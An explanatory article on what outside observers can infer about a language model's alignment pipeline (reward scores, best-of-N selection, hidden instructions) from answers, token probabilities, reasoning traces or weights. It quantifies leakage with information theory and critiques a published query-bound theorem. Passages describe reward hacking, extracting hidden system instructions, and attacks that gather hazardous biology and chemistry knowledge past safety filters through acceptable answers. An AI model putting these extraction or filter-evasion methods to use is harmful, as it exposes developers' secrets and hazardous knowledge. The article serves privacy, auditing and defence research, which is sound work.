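# What outside observers can learn about an AI model's alignment pipeline at different levels of access

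## The alignment pipeline and who sees which parts of it

An AI model's alignment pipeline is everything that shapes the model's behaviour towards what its developer wants. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the pipeline usually starts with preference data, records of which answer a person judged better out of two or more. Developers use these records to train a second model, the reward model, to give new answers a numerical score. They use the scores to train the language model further, to choose among several answers to the same request, or both. The pipeline also includes hidden instructions and filters.

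Most people outside the company see only the finished answer, but some see more. A software firm that pays for programmatic access (an API) may also receive the probability of each word, an auditor may see internal scores under a confidentiality agreement, and anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. What these observers can infer about the earlier stages depends on which intermediate results they see. This matters to the people whose judgements went into the preference data, to developers who regard the reward model as a trade secret, and to anyone who needs to know how a system behaves before its filters act.

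### One request from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a chat assistant, and a customer asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Before the question reaches the model, the provider's software adds instructions that the customer never sees, for example to keep answers short and to refer questions about doses to a pharmacist.

The software sends the instructions and the question together to the base policy, the model that produces candidate answers before selection or further preference training. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment) and draws one at random, so the same input can lead to different answers. The software collects four answers. Candidate A is a one-line warning. Candidate B is a short explanation of how ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, with advice to ask the pharmacist for an alternative.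 Candidate C has the same content at twice the length, and Candidate D is a false assurance that the combination carries no risk.

The reward model scores A at 1.2, B at 2.9, C at 2.7 and D at −0.4, so the software picks B. An output filter, a separate check for text the provider does not want to send, lets B through, and the customer reads it. If the filter had stopped B, the provider might have sent C or a stock refusal instead. The reply is therefore not always the highest-scoring candidate, and a customer who receives a refusal cannot tell whether the model wrote it or the filter inserted it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about auditors, who cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system if they can only send inputs and read outputs.

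Real deployments skip some of these steps and repeat others. Outsiders often do not know which, because some developers of leading systems keep most details private, as Casper and colleagues observed.

### How comparisons become scores

A reward model typically starts as a language model that developers alter to output a single number. Its training data contain a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. To connect numbers with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores r(A) and r(B) into a probability:

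P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the reward model so that this formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. In the pharmacy example, B scores 0.2 higher than C, which corresponds to a 55% chance that a person would prefer B. B scores 3.3 higher than D, which corresponds to a 96% chance.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. If the reward model added five points to every answer to a given prompt, its predictions would stay the same, so a single score means little without scores for other answers to the same prompt. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) question whether a true numerical reward exists, beyond an ordering of answers, when people provide only comparisons.

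The scores are also imperfect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the scarcity of good human labels and the difficulty of expressing goals such as safety as a number. Relying heavily on a flawed score can make answers worse, which researchers call reward hacking. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) measured this effect on grade-school mathematics problems, using a small language model to generate 4,096 candidate answers per problem. When a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose the answer, accuracy fell 5.2% relative to the base policy. With a different, 3-billion-parameter reward model, it rose 7.6%, so users of the two systems would get noticeably different answers from the same base policy.

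### Training with the scores, or selecting with them

Developers can use a reward model for reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalise drift from the original model, because the scores become unreliable for answers unlike those people judged. Khalaf and colleagues write the quantity to maximise as the expected reward minus 1/λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. In the optimal distribution, each answer's probability is its original probability times exp(λ × score), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A larger λ gives the scores more influence. The provider can switch the reward model off after training, and its effect remains in the language model's weights.

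Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference comparisons without a separate reward model. There is still an implicit score, because the change in an answer's probability between the original model and the trained one shows whether training favoured that answer.

The other way is to leave the language model alone and use the reward model at serving time. The standard method is best-of-N, which *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes as drawing N candidates independently from the base policy, scoring each with the reward model, and returning the candidate with the highest score. The pharmacy assistant used it with N = 4. Providers can combine the two routes, since the base policy may already have gone through preference training.

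Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so B would still win if the reward model doubled every score. A variant called soft best-of-N draws the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score), so the gaps between scores matter. With λ = 1, the pharmacy customer would receive B in 49% of cases, C in 40%, A in 9% and the dangerous D in 2%.

Jain and colleagues also derive how ordinary best-of-N changes the probability of an answer y, on the assumption that no two answers tie:

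P(y returned) = N × P(y under the base policy) × F(y)^(N−1)

Here F(y) is the chance that a fresh candidate scores no higher than y. With N = 4, an answer in the middle of the score range becomes half as likely as before, and an answer at the top becomes four times as likely. Customers may therefore receive B often because the base policy writes it often or because the reward model ranks it highly, and they cannot tell which by counting replies to one prompt. It is also hard to tell whether best-of-N or reinforcement learning was used, because both can produce nearly the same distribution of answers.

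### What an outsider may want to learn

Outsiders may want to learn about a single preference record or about the dataset as a whole. Jain and colleagues consider an adversary who wants to know whether a particular comparison was in the reward model's training set, which is called membership inference. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers an attacker who has the prompt and both answers and tries to infer the label, which records the answer the person preferred. Many preferences are obvious from the text, so a correct guess proves little, and the paper counts only the advantage that training adds. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, studied properties of a whole dataset. They fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors and tried to estimate facts such as the share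 of female patients. Their data were not preference records, but a developer might also want to hide who its raters were or what they discussed.

The reward model is a second target. A competitor that wants to imitate a best-of-N service needs only the reward model's ranking of answers. An observer needs the actual scores to reproduce soft best-of-N or to find out how close a bad answer came to being selected.

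Outsiders may also ask how the base policy behaves without a reward model selecting among its answers. Suppose it writes a dangerous answer once in 20 draws, and the reward model always ranks such answers last. With four candidates per request, a dangerous answer gets through only if all four are dangerous, about once in 160,000 requests. A tester who could read the candidates would find this fault within minutes, but would almost certainly miss it by reading only the final answers.

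The hidden instructions are of interest for more ordinary reasons. A customer of the pharmacy might want to know whether the instructions include recommending the chain's own brand.

### The views

A view is everything that one observer receives in reply to one request. Seven views cover most of the cases that matter:

- **Final answer only.** The observer reads B.
- **Answer plus candidates.** The observer reads A, B, C and D and knows that B won, but not how the other three compare.
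- **Plus ranking.** The observer also learns the order B, C, A, D.
- **Plus scores.** The observer also learns that B barely beat C and that D was far behind.
- **Token probabilities.** The observer receives the probability that the model gave to each token of the answer, sometimes with those of a few alternatives. Providers usually report the logarithm, or logprob.
- **Reasoning trace.** The observer reads the text that the model wrote while working towards its answer, in full or in summary.
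- **Weights.** The observer holds the model's parameters and can run it on any input.

The first four views are nested, so an observer who also has the scores can still infer anything that the final answer alone would support. Token probabilities and reasoning traces can accompany any of the four. Access to the weights does not necessarily include these views. Someone who downloads a model can compute token probabilities for any text and generate as many answers as they like, but the download may not include the reward model, the hidden instructions or the filter. A single ranked list from the live service may therefore reveal more about how the reward model orders answers than the weights do.

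The table shows who typically has what. Services differ, and contracts can change any cell.

| What the observer sees | Chat user | API customer | External auditor | Insider | Anyone, for open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | yes | yes | yes | yes | from their own copy |
| Candidates | rarely | rarely | by agreement | yes | can draw their own |
| Ranking | rarely | rarely | by agreement | yes | only with the reward model |
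| Reward scores | no | rarely | by agreement | yes | only with the reward model |
| Token probabilities | no | on some services | by agreement | yes | yes |
| Reasoning trace | sometimes, often as a summary | sometimes | by agreement | yes | yes, if the model writes one |
| Weights | no | no | rarely | some staff | yes |

An API customer who sends the same question ten times to a best-of-N service sees ten winning responses but none of the losing candidates. What an auditor can see depends heavily on the developer's goodwill. According to Casper and colleagues, public information as of January 2024 indicated that outside auditors of leading proprietary systems worked mainly from inputs and outputs, with limited documentation such as model cards (short published summaries of a model).

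### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers often reduce all this to three labels from software testing. Black-box access means someone can send inputs and read outputs. White-box access means they can inspect the model's internals, including its weights. Grey-box access is somewhere in between, and authors disagree about where.

Casper and colleagues define a grey-box observer as someone with limited access to the model's inner workings, such as the activations of its artificial neurons or its sampling probabilities. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, focus instead on access to the training data. Their grey-box observer can query the model, knows the structure of its training data, and holds some of that data.

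Wu and Cao can classify the same person differently from Casper and colleagues. An API customer who receives token probabilities but knows nothing about the training data has grey-box access for Casper and colleagues, whereas Wu and Cao list methods that rely on token probabilities under black-box access. Wu and Cao would classify a former contractor who kept part of the training data but can otherwise only read the service's answers as having grey-box access. Casper and colleagues would call this black-box access combined with some "outside-the-box" access, their term for information about a system's development and deployment, such as code, documentation and data.

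Other papers also define these access levels differently. Huang, Yadav and colleagues give their grey-box adversary the fine-tuning procedure, the size of the dataset and a set of similar data. Wu and Cao include the full training dataset in white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, includes the weights, training procedure and source code but typically not the training data. Wu and Cao also criticize some studies for claiming a black-box setting when they really use a grey-box one. A reader who compares leakage results by label alone may therefore be comparing observers with different access.

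Listing the visible fields avoids the problem. *TUPLE-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for models that choose from a fixed set of categories, does this. It collected 1,440 valid responses from each system, all with probability and confidence fields, and could examine five release views of the same decisions. Readers can check such a result against the fields that a real service returns.

The fields leave out what the observer may do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists an attacker's knowledge and capabilities separately in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a similar distinction is useful here. An access level combines a view with what the observer may ask and how often. Two customers who receive identical fields have very different access if one can send ten questions a day and the other ten million, or if only one can write the opening words of the answer and let the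 model continue.

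## How to measure what a view reveals

A provider deciding whether to return token probabilities, or an auditor asking for reward scores, needs to know how much those fields would reveal. Some pairs of views can be compared by logic alone. For the rest, researchers use measures from data privacy research and from information theory, which quantifies uncertainty in bits.

### Comparing views without a number

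If someone can compute one view from another, the computed view cannot reveal more about any secret. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. For a secret S, a full view V, and a reduced view W that depends on the secret only through V:

I(S; W) ≤ I(S; V)

Here I is mutual information, which the next subsection introduces. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) uses the inequality to prove limits that apply to every method of analysis. An observer computes a guess about the secret from the view, so the guess can't contain more information about the secret than the view does.

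The rule applies to the four nested views, from the final answer up to the reward scores. It also means that rounding the scores or adding random noise to them cannot make them reveal more.

The rule does not apply if the reduced view also depends on the secret in a way that bypasses the fuller view. Suppose a provider hides the reasoning trace and returns a summary written by a second model. The summary reveals no more than the trace would if the second model reads only the trace, but if it also reads the hidden instructions, the summary may contain details of them that are not in the trace. Likewise, a stock refusal can reveal something about the output filter that the candidates and their scores do not.

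Many views cannot be ranked in this way. An API customer may receive token probabilities while a chat user reads a reasoning trace, and neither can work out what the other sees. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell implies that one view is at least as useful as another for every possible decision only if someone could produce the second by processing the first, perhaps with added randomness (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017, *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*). If neither view can be produced from the other in this way, each is better for some decision.

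One of their examples, adapted to the pharmacy, shows why. An observer wants to know whether the hidden instructions include one to promote the chain's own brand, and starts with even odds. The first view contains a sign in 90% of cases where the instruction is present, and never otherwise. The second contains a sign in 90% of cases where the instruction is absent, and never otherwise. Both provide 0.76 bits of information on average. A journalist who will publish only with proof of promotion should choose the first view, and a regulator who needs proof that there is none should choose the second.

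### Mutual information, the average measure

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is before seeing anything. If a secret has K equally likely values, its entropy is log₂ K bits, so a coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the pharmacy's hidden instructions contain a random four-digit discount code for staff, the code's entropy is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which a view reduces that uncertainty:

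I(S; V) = H(S) − H(S | V) = Σ p(s, v) × log₂ [ p(s, v) / (p(s) × p(v)) ]

H(S) is the entropy of the secret, H(S | V) is the average entropy that remains after the observer sees the view, and the sum runs over all combinations of secret and view. Suppose assistants with the brand instruction mention the brand in 80% of their replies, and assistants without it mention the brand in 20%. An observer who starts with a 50% probability that the assistant has the instruction moves to 80% after a reply that mentions the brand and to 20% after a reply that doesn't. In both cases the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so one reply provides 0.28 bits.

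Nobody can list every possible reply of a real language model, so researchers estimate how much the replies reveal. They often train a second model, called a decoder, to guess a secret from the replies, then measure how uncertain its guesses remain. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, using random numbers that commercial models were told to keep confidential. A two-digit number holds 6.64 bits. With the most revealing prompts and the best decoder, the remaining uncertainty fell to 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 6.62 bits for GPT-5.4 nano. A better decoder might extract more, so this method gives only a lower bound on what a view reveals.

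Because mutual information is an average, it can hide rare but serious leaks. If an assistant prints the full discount code once in 1,000 replies and otherwise reveals nothing about it, each reply provides only 0.013 bits on average. Another assistant might provide the same average by giving a faint hint in every reply. The first assistant is much worse for a company that cannot tolerate a single disclosure.

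More bits do not always lead to better decisions either. In another example by Rauh and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions in a world with three possible states. Each action brings a reward of 1 in a different state, and neither brings a reward in the third. One signal carries 0.31 bits about the state and lets the agent get an average reward of 0.5. The other carries 0.66 bits, but the average reward is only 0.375 because much of the information is about the third state, where the choice makes no difference. An observer who cares about one fact should therefore measure the information about that fact rather than about the pipeline in general.

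### From bits to a number of replies

Fano's inequality connects mutual information with the chance of guessing a secret. If the secret has K possible values and the observer guesses wrongly with probability e, then:

H(S | guess) ≤ H₂(e) + e × log₂(K − 1)

H₂(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. Scarlett and Cevher explain the right-hand side as two questions that would settle the remaining doubt. The first is whether the guess is correct, which takes H₂(e) bits to answer. The second, needed only if the guess is wrong, is which of the other K − 1 values is correct.

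For the four-digit code and a 5% error rate, the calculation is:

- **Initial uncertainty:** log₂ 10,000 = 13.29 bits.
- **Uncertainty that a 5% error rate allows:** 0.29 + 0.05 × 13.29 = 0.95 bits.
- **Information the observer must obtain:** 13.29 − 0.95 = 12.34 bits.
- **Replies needed at 0.5 bits each:** at least 25.
- **Replies needed at 0.05 bits each:** at least 247.

These are minimums. The observer may need many more replies, because successive replies may repeat the same information and the observer may not know how to extract it. The minimum is lower for an observer who needs less information or already knows more. At 0.5 bits per reply, an observer who wants only the first two digits needs at least 13 replies, and one who knows that the code is a year between 1950 and 2009 needs at least 11.

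The minimum also holds for an observer who chooses each question based on earlier replies, as long as each reply depends only on the secret and the current question. However, Scarlett and Cevher warn that by the time the observer asks a later question, the secret may no longer be uniformly random from their standpoint. For example, an assistant might confirm the last two digits of the code only to people who supply the first two. Its replies would be almost worthless to a newcomer but very informative to someone who already has half the code. The 0.5-bit figure must therefore be a ceiling for every question the observer could ask at every stage, including questions that supply the beginning of the answer if the service allows prefix control.

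### Differential privacy, the worst-case measure

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one person from a computation on many people's data. A procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outputs O:

P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O)

In this formula, e is the constant, about 2.718. A small ε means that the person's data hardly affect what anyone sees. The condition covers every output, however rare, so a serious leak counts even if the average leak is small. If the discount code were one person's data, the assistant that prints it once in 1,000 replies would fail the test for every finite ε, because some outputs would be possible with that person's code and impossible with a different code.

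For example, a developer might flip each recorded preference with probability 25% before training a reward model. Any result is then at most three times as likely under one true choice as under the other (ε = ln 3, or about 1.1). An observer who initially thought the rater equally likely to have preferred either answer can become at most 75% confident about which one the rater chose. This limit holds however many questions the observer asks the finished system, because the system was trained only on the randomized choices. Flipping protects only the choice, so anyone who can see the record can still read the prompt and the answers.

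The guarantee weakens when one person contributes more data. With ten choices from the same rater, the factor of three becomes 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which is practically no protection. The guarantee also weakens over repeated replies if a provider adds fresh noise to each one instead of protecting the training data once. If each reply has ε = 0.1, then 100 replies have a combined ε of up to 10, a factor of about 22,000. Private selection algorithms, which use calibrated randomness to choose among candidates, must also account for repeated requests.

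Differential privacy is designed to leave facts about the whole dataset visible. With 100,000 of these randomised choices, a researcher could estimate the share of raters who preferred the longer answer to within about 0.6 percentage points, while learning little about any one rater. A developer who wants to conceal its raters' overall preferences, or its hidden instructions, needs another form of protection.

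### When only some conclusions matter

Both measures treat all knowledge about the secret alike. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure for cases where only certain conclusions are harmful. The paper distinguishes security adversaries, who try to make a model produce a forbidden output, from inferential adversaries, who try to learn something forbidden from outputs that may each be acceptable. Someone who reconstructs a reward model from a model's ordinary replies to customers is an inferential adversary, and a filter that checks one reply at a time may not block any of them.

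Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the adversary's belief in the forbidden answer before and after the exchange:

leakage = p(after) × log [ p(after) / p(before) ]

The first factor gives more weight to beliefs that end up strong. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so the logarithm is the same, but the formula gives 2.85 bits for the first and 0.03 bits for the second. The measure also differs from mutual information because it counts only movement towards forbidden answers. If the replies persuade the adversary of something harmless and wrong, mutual information can be high while this measure stays low.

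Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry to compare two attacks by a small language model on a larger one behind safety filters. One attack gathered information from acceptable answers, and the other tried to force forbidden ones. On the biology questions, average leakage was 0.95 for the first attack and 0.43 for the second, or 0.59 and 0.28 with a different small model. Leakage on the chemistry questions was also higher for the first attack, but the difference was not statistically significant for one of the two small models. An evaluation that counts only forbidden outputs would have missed much of this leakage.

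### Kaneko and Baldwin's experiment

The most direct attempt to measure how leakage changes between views dates from October 2025. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, compared four disclosure settings:

- the answer alone
- the answer with token-level scores (logits, from which a model computes its token probabilities)
- the answer with the reasoning trace
- the answer with both

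The seven models were GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 wrote their traces because the prompt asked them to think step by step, so these results may not carry over to the hidden reasoning of later models.

The three tasks were recovering the hidden instructions, obtaining a reply that a safety classifier flags as harmful, and recovering text that the researchers had made a model unlearn. An attempt at either recovery task succeeded if the output's similarity to the original text was at least 0.80. Kaneko and Baldwin allowed up to 2,000 queries per attempt and counted how many it took to succeed.

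With the answer alone, success took about a thousand queries. Adding logits reduced this to about a hundred, and adding the full reasoning trace reduced it to a few dozen. These figures are best read as orders of magnitude, because the paper elsewhere puts the saving from showing both logits and traces at roughly a factor of ten, less than the saving it reports from traces alone.

To estimate mutual information, the researchers trained a small network to relate what the observer saw to whether the attempt succeeded. They used three standard estimators and kept the highest result. They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated bits per query, both on logarithmic scales. If doubling the bits per query halves the number of queries, the points lie on a line with a slope of −1.

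| Model | Slope when queries used earlier replies | Slope when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

For methods that learned from earlier replies, the slopes are very close to −1. Kaneko and Baldwin write that none differed significantly from that value, but their table gives p = 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. The table reports each model's smallest p-value from three tasks, and one value that low among 21 tests would be unsurprising even if every true slope were −1. Extra fields help only an observer who uses them, since methods that ignored earlier replies needed far more queries and did not follow the line.

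The relation also held when the researchers made the models' word choices less random. Estimated leakage fell and the number of queries rose, again with a slope near −1.

### Where the theorem fails

Kaneko and Baldwin also present a theorem, according to which any observer needs at least this many queries:

N ≥ log₂(1 / error) / I

Here *I* is the largest number of bits one query can reveal about the secret. The bound covers both yes/no secrets and secrets with many values. *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from language models, reuses it unchanged.

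The formula cannot be right for yes/no secrets. Suppose a single reply reveals with certainty whether the brand instruction exists. That reply provides one bit, so the observer reaches an error rate of zero with one query. But the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for an error rate of 1% (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6) and ten for 0.1%.

The proof misapplies Fano's inequality, which requires N × I to be at least the initial entropy minus the uncertainty that the permitted error allows. For a yes/no secret, the initial entropy is at most one bit, so the inequality can never require N × I to exceed one bit, however small the error. The proof shows that the permitted uncertainty is below log₂(1/error), but this does not imply its conclusion that N × I must be above log₂(1/error).

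When a secret has many possible values, the formula can give a correct but weak lower bound. For the four-digit code at 0.5 bits per reply and 5% error, it gives a minimum of nine replies, while Fano's inequality gives 25. The derivation for this case requires (1 − error) × log₂ K − 1 to be at least log₂(1/error), where K is the number of possible values. At 5% error, K must be at least 49.

A second theorem in the paper is meant to show that an observer can achieve the stated number for a yes/no secret. The proof uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence D, which here measures how much evidence an average reply provides for the true answer over the false one. The divergence depends on which answer is true, and the proof wrongly equates mutual information with the average of the two directions (a symmetrised divergence). Bounds in Scarlett and Cevher imply that, for an evenly balanced yes/no secret,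 mutual information is at most half of that average. The gap has no upper limit, because a perfectly revealing reply has infinite divergence but only one bit of mutual information.

This second error is less serious because it makes the observer look slower than they are. The same bounds imply that D is at least twice the mutual information, so an observer can finish, on average, in about half the queries that the formula gives, plus a fixed extra amount. This is another reason to doubt that the formula gives a minimum.

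### What holds for yes/no secrets

The right tool here is sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed for quality control. The observer adds up the evidence after each reply and stops when it points strongly enough to one answer. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The average number is approximately:

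N ≈ log₂(1 / error) / D

Suppose each reply independently points to the correct answer 55% of the time, and the observer wants an error rate of 1%. One reply provides 0.0072 bits of mutual information, and the divergence is 0.029 bits. The observer can count how many replies point each way and stop when one side leads by 23.

| Method or bound | Replies for 1% error |
|---|---|
| Minimum from Fano's inequality | 128 |
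| Sequential test, on average | about 225 |
| Majority vote over a fixed number of replies | about 540 |
| Minimum claimed by Kaneko and Baldwin | about 920 |

Both practical methods succeed with far fewer replies than the claimed minimum, but all four numbers are within a factor of about seven of one another. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) helps explain why. It studies how many observations it takes to tell two distributions apart when the number is fixed in advance. For an evenly balanced secret, that number is proportional, up to constant factors, to log(1/error) divided by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much the two distributions differ. The paper's results also imply that, when each reply reveals little, the squared distance is proportional to mutual information, again up to constant factors. The inverse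 relation between leakage and queries is therefore roughly right for a balanced yes/no question when each reply reveals little, but it fails when one reply reveals a lot.

The number of replies a tester needs also depends on how common the brand instruction is. In an example adapted from Pensia and colleagues, assistants with the instruction recommend the brand in 1% of replies, and assistants without it never do. If one assistant in 1,000 has the instruction, a tester who always answers "no" is wrong 0.1% of the time, and can cut that to 0.01% by checking about 230 replies. If 999 in 1,000 have it, a tester who always answers "yes" is also wrong 0.1% of the time, but needs about 920 replies to reach 0.01%, because it takes a longer run without a recommendation to outweigh the high starting odds that the instruction is there.

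Observers can often choose their questions as well. *Active sequential hypothesis testing* (2012) gives upper limits on the length of such a search that combine two terms, which correspond roughly to narrowing down the possibilities and then confirming the leading one. The first term is the initial entropy divided by the mutual information per observation. The second is a logarithmic term for the required accuracy divided by a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Because the two stages depend on different measures of information, a single figure for bits per query cannot describe the whole search.

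### How far to trust the inverse relation

In these experiments, observers who saw and used logits or reasoning traces needed far fewer attempts. The failure of the theorem does not invalidate this finding, because the query counts do not depend on the formula.

The slopes near −1 are harder to interpret because the theorem's "secret" is a fixed fact that the observer tries to discover, while in the experiment the researchers estimated information about whether an attempt succeeded. For harmful replies, a classifier judged success by reading the reply, so the complete reply determines the result. The mutual information between the two therefore equals the entropy of success, which depends on how often attempts succeed. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the entropy is 0.011 bits and success takes about 1,000 attempts. If one in 100 succeeds, it is 0.081 bits and about 100 attempts. The number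 of attempts falls tenfold as the information rises about sevenfold, even though nobody has inferred anything about the model. Part of the measured relation may therefore come from how the researchers defined success. This concern is smaller for hidden instructions, because judging success there requires the original text as well as the reply.

The formula is most useful for comparing views of the same system on the same task. If adding token probabilities raises the estimated leakage from 0.01 to 0.1 bits per reply, a capable observer should need roughly a tenth as many replies. A query limit based on the formula does not guarantee that observers who stay below it will fail.

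*How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' university, suggests treating leakage as a budget in which the bits leaked per query times the number of queries limits an observer's progress. Fano's inequality supports this for a secret with many possible values. A customer who may send 100 requests a day and learns at most 0.05 bits from each gains no more than five bits a day, so recovering the four-digit code with 5% error would take at least three days. The upper limit on bits per query is difficult to establish because, as the article acknowledges, the leakage figures are approximations, and the estimators behind them are designed to give lower bounds. A provider that uses a lower bound in this calculation will overestimate how long the secret is safe.

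## What the final answer alone reveals

A customer who reads one reply from the pharmacy assistant learns almost nothing about the reward model. After a thousand replies to the same question, the customer can estimate how often the assistant gives each answer. Those frequencies depend on the reward model's scores, which the provider never shows to anyone. What the customer can infer from the frequencies depends on how the provider used the scores and what the customer can compare the replies with.

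### The mark left by best-of-N

The earlier formula for best-of-N applies when no two answers tie and any particular wording is rare, as it is for long replies. Any of the N draws can be the one that produces an answer y, and the other N − 1 candidates all score lower with probability F(y)^(N−1), so:

P(y returned) = N × P(y under the base policy) × F(y)^(N−1)

The probability that the service returns an answer y, divided by the probability that the base policy writes it, is N·F(y)^(N−1), where F(y) is the answer's percentile under the reward model, written as a fraction. If N = 4 and the service returns an answer 2.916 times as often as the base policy writes it, then F³ = 2.916 / 4 = 0.729 and F = 0.9. The reward model therefore scores this answer above 90% of what the base policy writes for that prompt.

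The observer has recovered a rank but not a score, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The answer at the 90th percentile might score almost as well as the best one or far worse.

An observer who does not know N can still rank answers, because a higher ratio always means a higher rank, but cannot be sure of their percentiles. A ratio of 2.916 would mean the 99th percentile with three candidates and the 87th with eight. Poor answers are also hard to rank because the service rarely returns them. With N = 4, an answer at the 10th percentile appears 250 times less often than it would without selection.

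The formula needs a correction when the base policy often repeats itself. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give an exact version for a finite set of answers with different scores:

P(y returned) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

Here F⁻(y) is the chance that a new candidate scores strictly lower than y. The first term is the chance that no candidate scores higher than y, and the second removes the cases in which y was never sampled. If the base policy produces only two answers, each half the time, the better one's share can at most double. With N = 4 its ratio is 1.875, and the simpler formula would wrongly put that answer at the 78th percentile.

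Selection also makes a service easy to tell apart from its base policy, at least for someone who knows both distributions. Beirami and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N selection, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers give as the exact value. For N = 4, this limit is 0.92 bits per reply. By Wald's approximation, an observer would need about seven replies on average to recognise best-of-4 with a 1% error rate, and more if the base policy has only a few possible answers.

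### The mark left by training

A provider that trains the model with the scores leaves a different mark. With β as the weight on the penalty for drifting from the base policy (the 1/λ of Khalaf and colleagues), the optimal trained model multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, published in 2025, rearranges this relation to recover the reward. In logarithms:

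log [ P(y after training) / P(y under the base policy) ] = r(y)/β − log Z(x)

The rescaling factor Z(x) is the same for every answer to prompt x, so it cancels when an observer compares two answers. If training with β = 1 multiplies the ratio of B answers to D answers by 27, then B's score is higher than D's by ln 27, or about 3.3.

The table compares the two methods on the four pharmacy answers, assuming the base policy writes only those answers, each 25% of the time. In the last two columns, the reward model scores B at 4.9 instead of 2.9.

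| Answer | Score | Best-of-4 | Trained, β = 1 | Best-of-4, B at 4.9 | Trained, B at 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, short explanation | 2.9 | 68.4% | 49.1% | 68.4% | 87.7% |
| C, long explanation | 2.7 | 25.4% | 40.2% | 25.4% | 9.7% |
| A, one-line warning | 1.2 | 5.9% | 9.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| D, false assurance | −0.4 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The higher score for B changes nothing under best-of-4, because B was already first. The trained model returns B far more often.

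An observer cannot always tell from the replies whether the provider used best-of-N or KL-penalised training. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that best-of-N produces exactly the distribution that KL-penalised training would produce with a different reward. When repeats are negligible, that reward is the logarithm of the answer's percentile, and β is 1/(N − 1). Someone who applies the training formula to a best-of-N service will therefore get transformed ranks that look like scores. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate match with the original scores under strong assumptions, and *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two methods converge for long outputs if N grows exponentially with their length.

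### The missing base policy

Both formulas start from a ratio, but an observer can get only its numerator from the final answers. A service with no reward model whose base policy writes B 68.4% of the time would return B as often as the best-of-4 service in the table.

Some observers can find out the base policy's probabilities. If the base policy is an open-weight model, they can compute them directly. If the provider also sells it without the selection step, an observer who can only sample from it has to estimate them by counting how often each answer appears. Suppose the base policy writes a certain answer 1% of the time and best-of-4 returns it 2.9% of the time. With 1,000 replies from each, the standard error of the estimated percentile is about 11 points, and with 10,000 from each, it is about 3.5 points.

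Long replies almost never recur word for word, so in practice the observer would count replies that share a feature, such as referring the customer to a pharmacist. The ratio then averages over all replies with that feature, good and bad, so it gives only a rough rank.

The calculation is much easier for someone who already has the scores. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, 2026) use the relation in the opposite direction. They score a pool of samples from the base policy, estimate each answer's rank, and calculate how much more often best-of-N would return it, without knowing the probability of any answer. This suits a company that runs its own selection on top of a purchased model, but an outsider who reads only final answers can't use the method because they don't have the scores.

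The choice of base policy also determines what the ratio measures. If the provider trained the model on preferences before adding best-of-N, a comparison with that model measures only the effect of selection, while a comparison with a version from before preference training measures the combined effect of training and selection.

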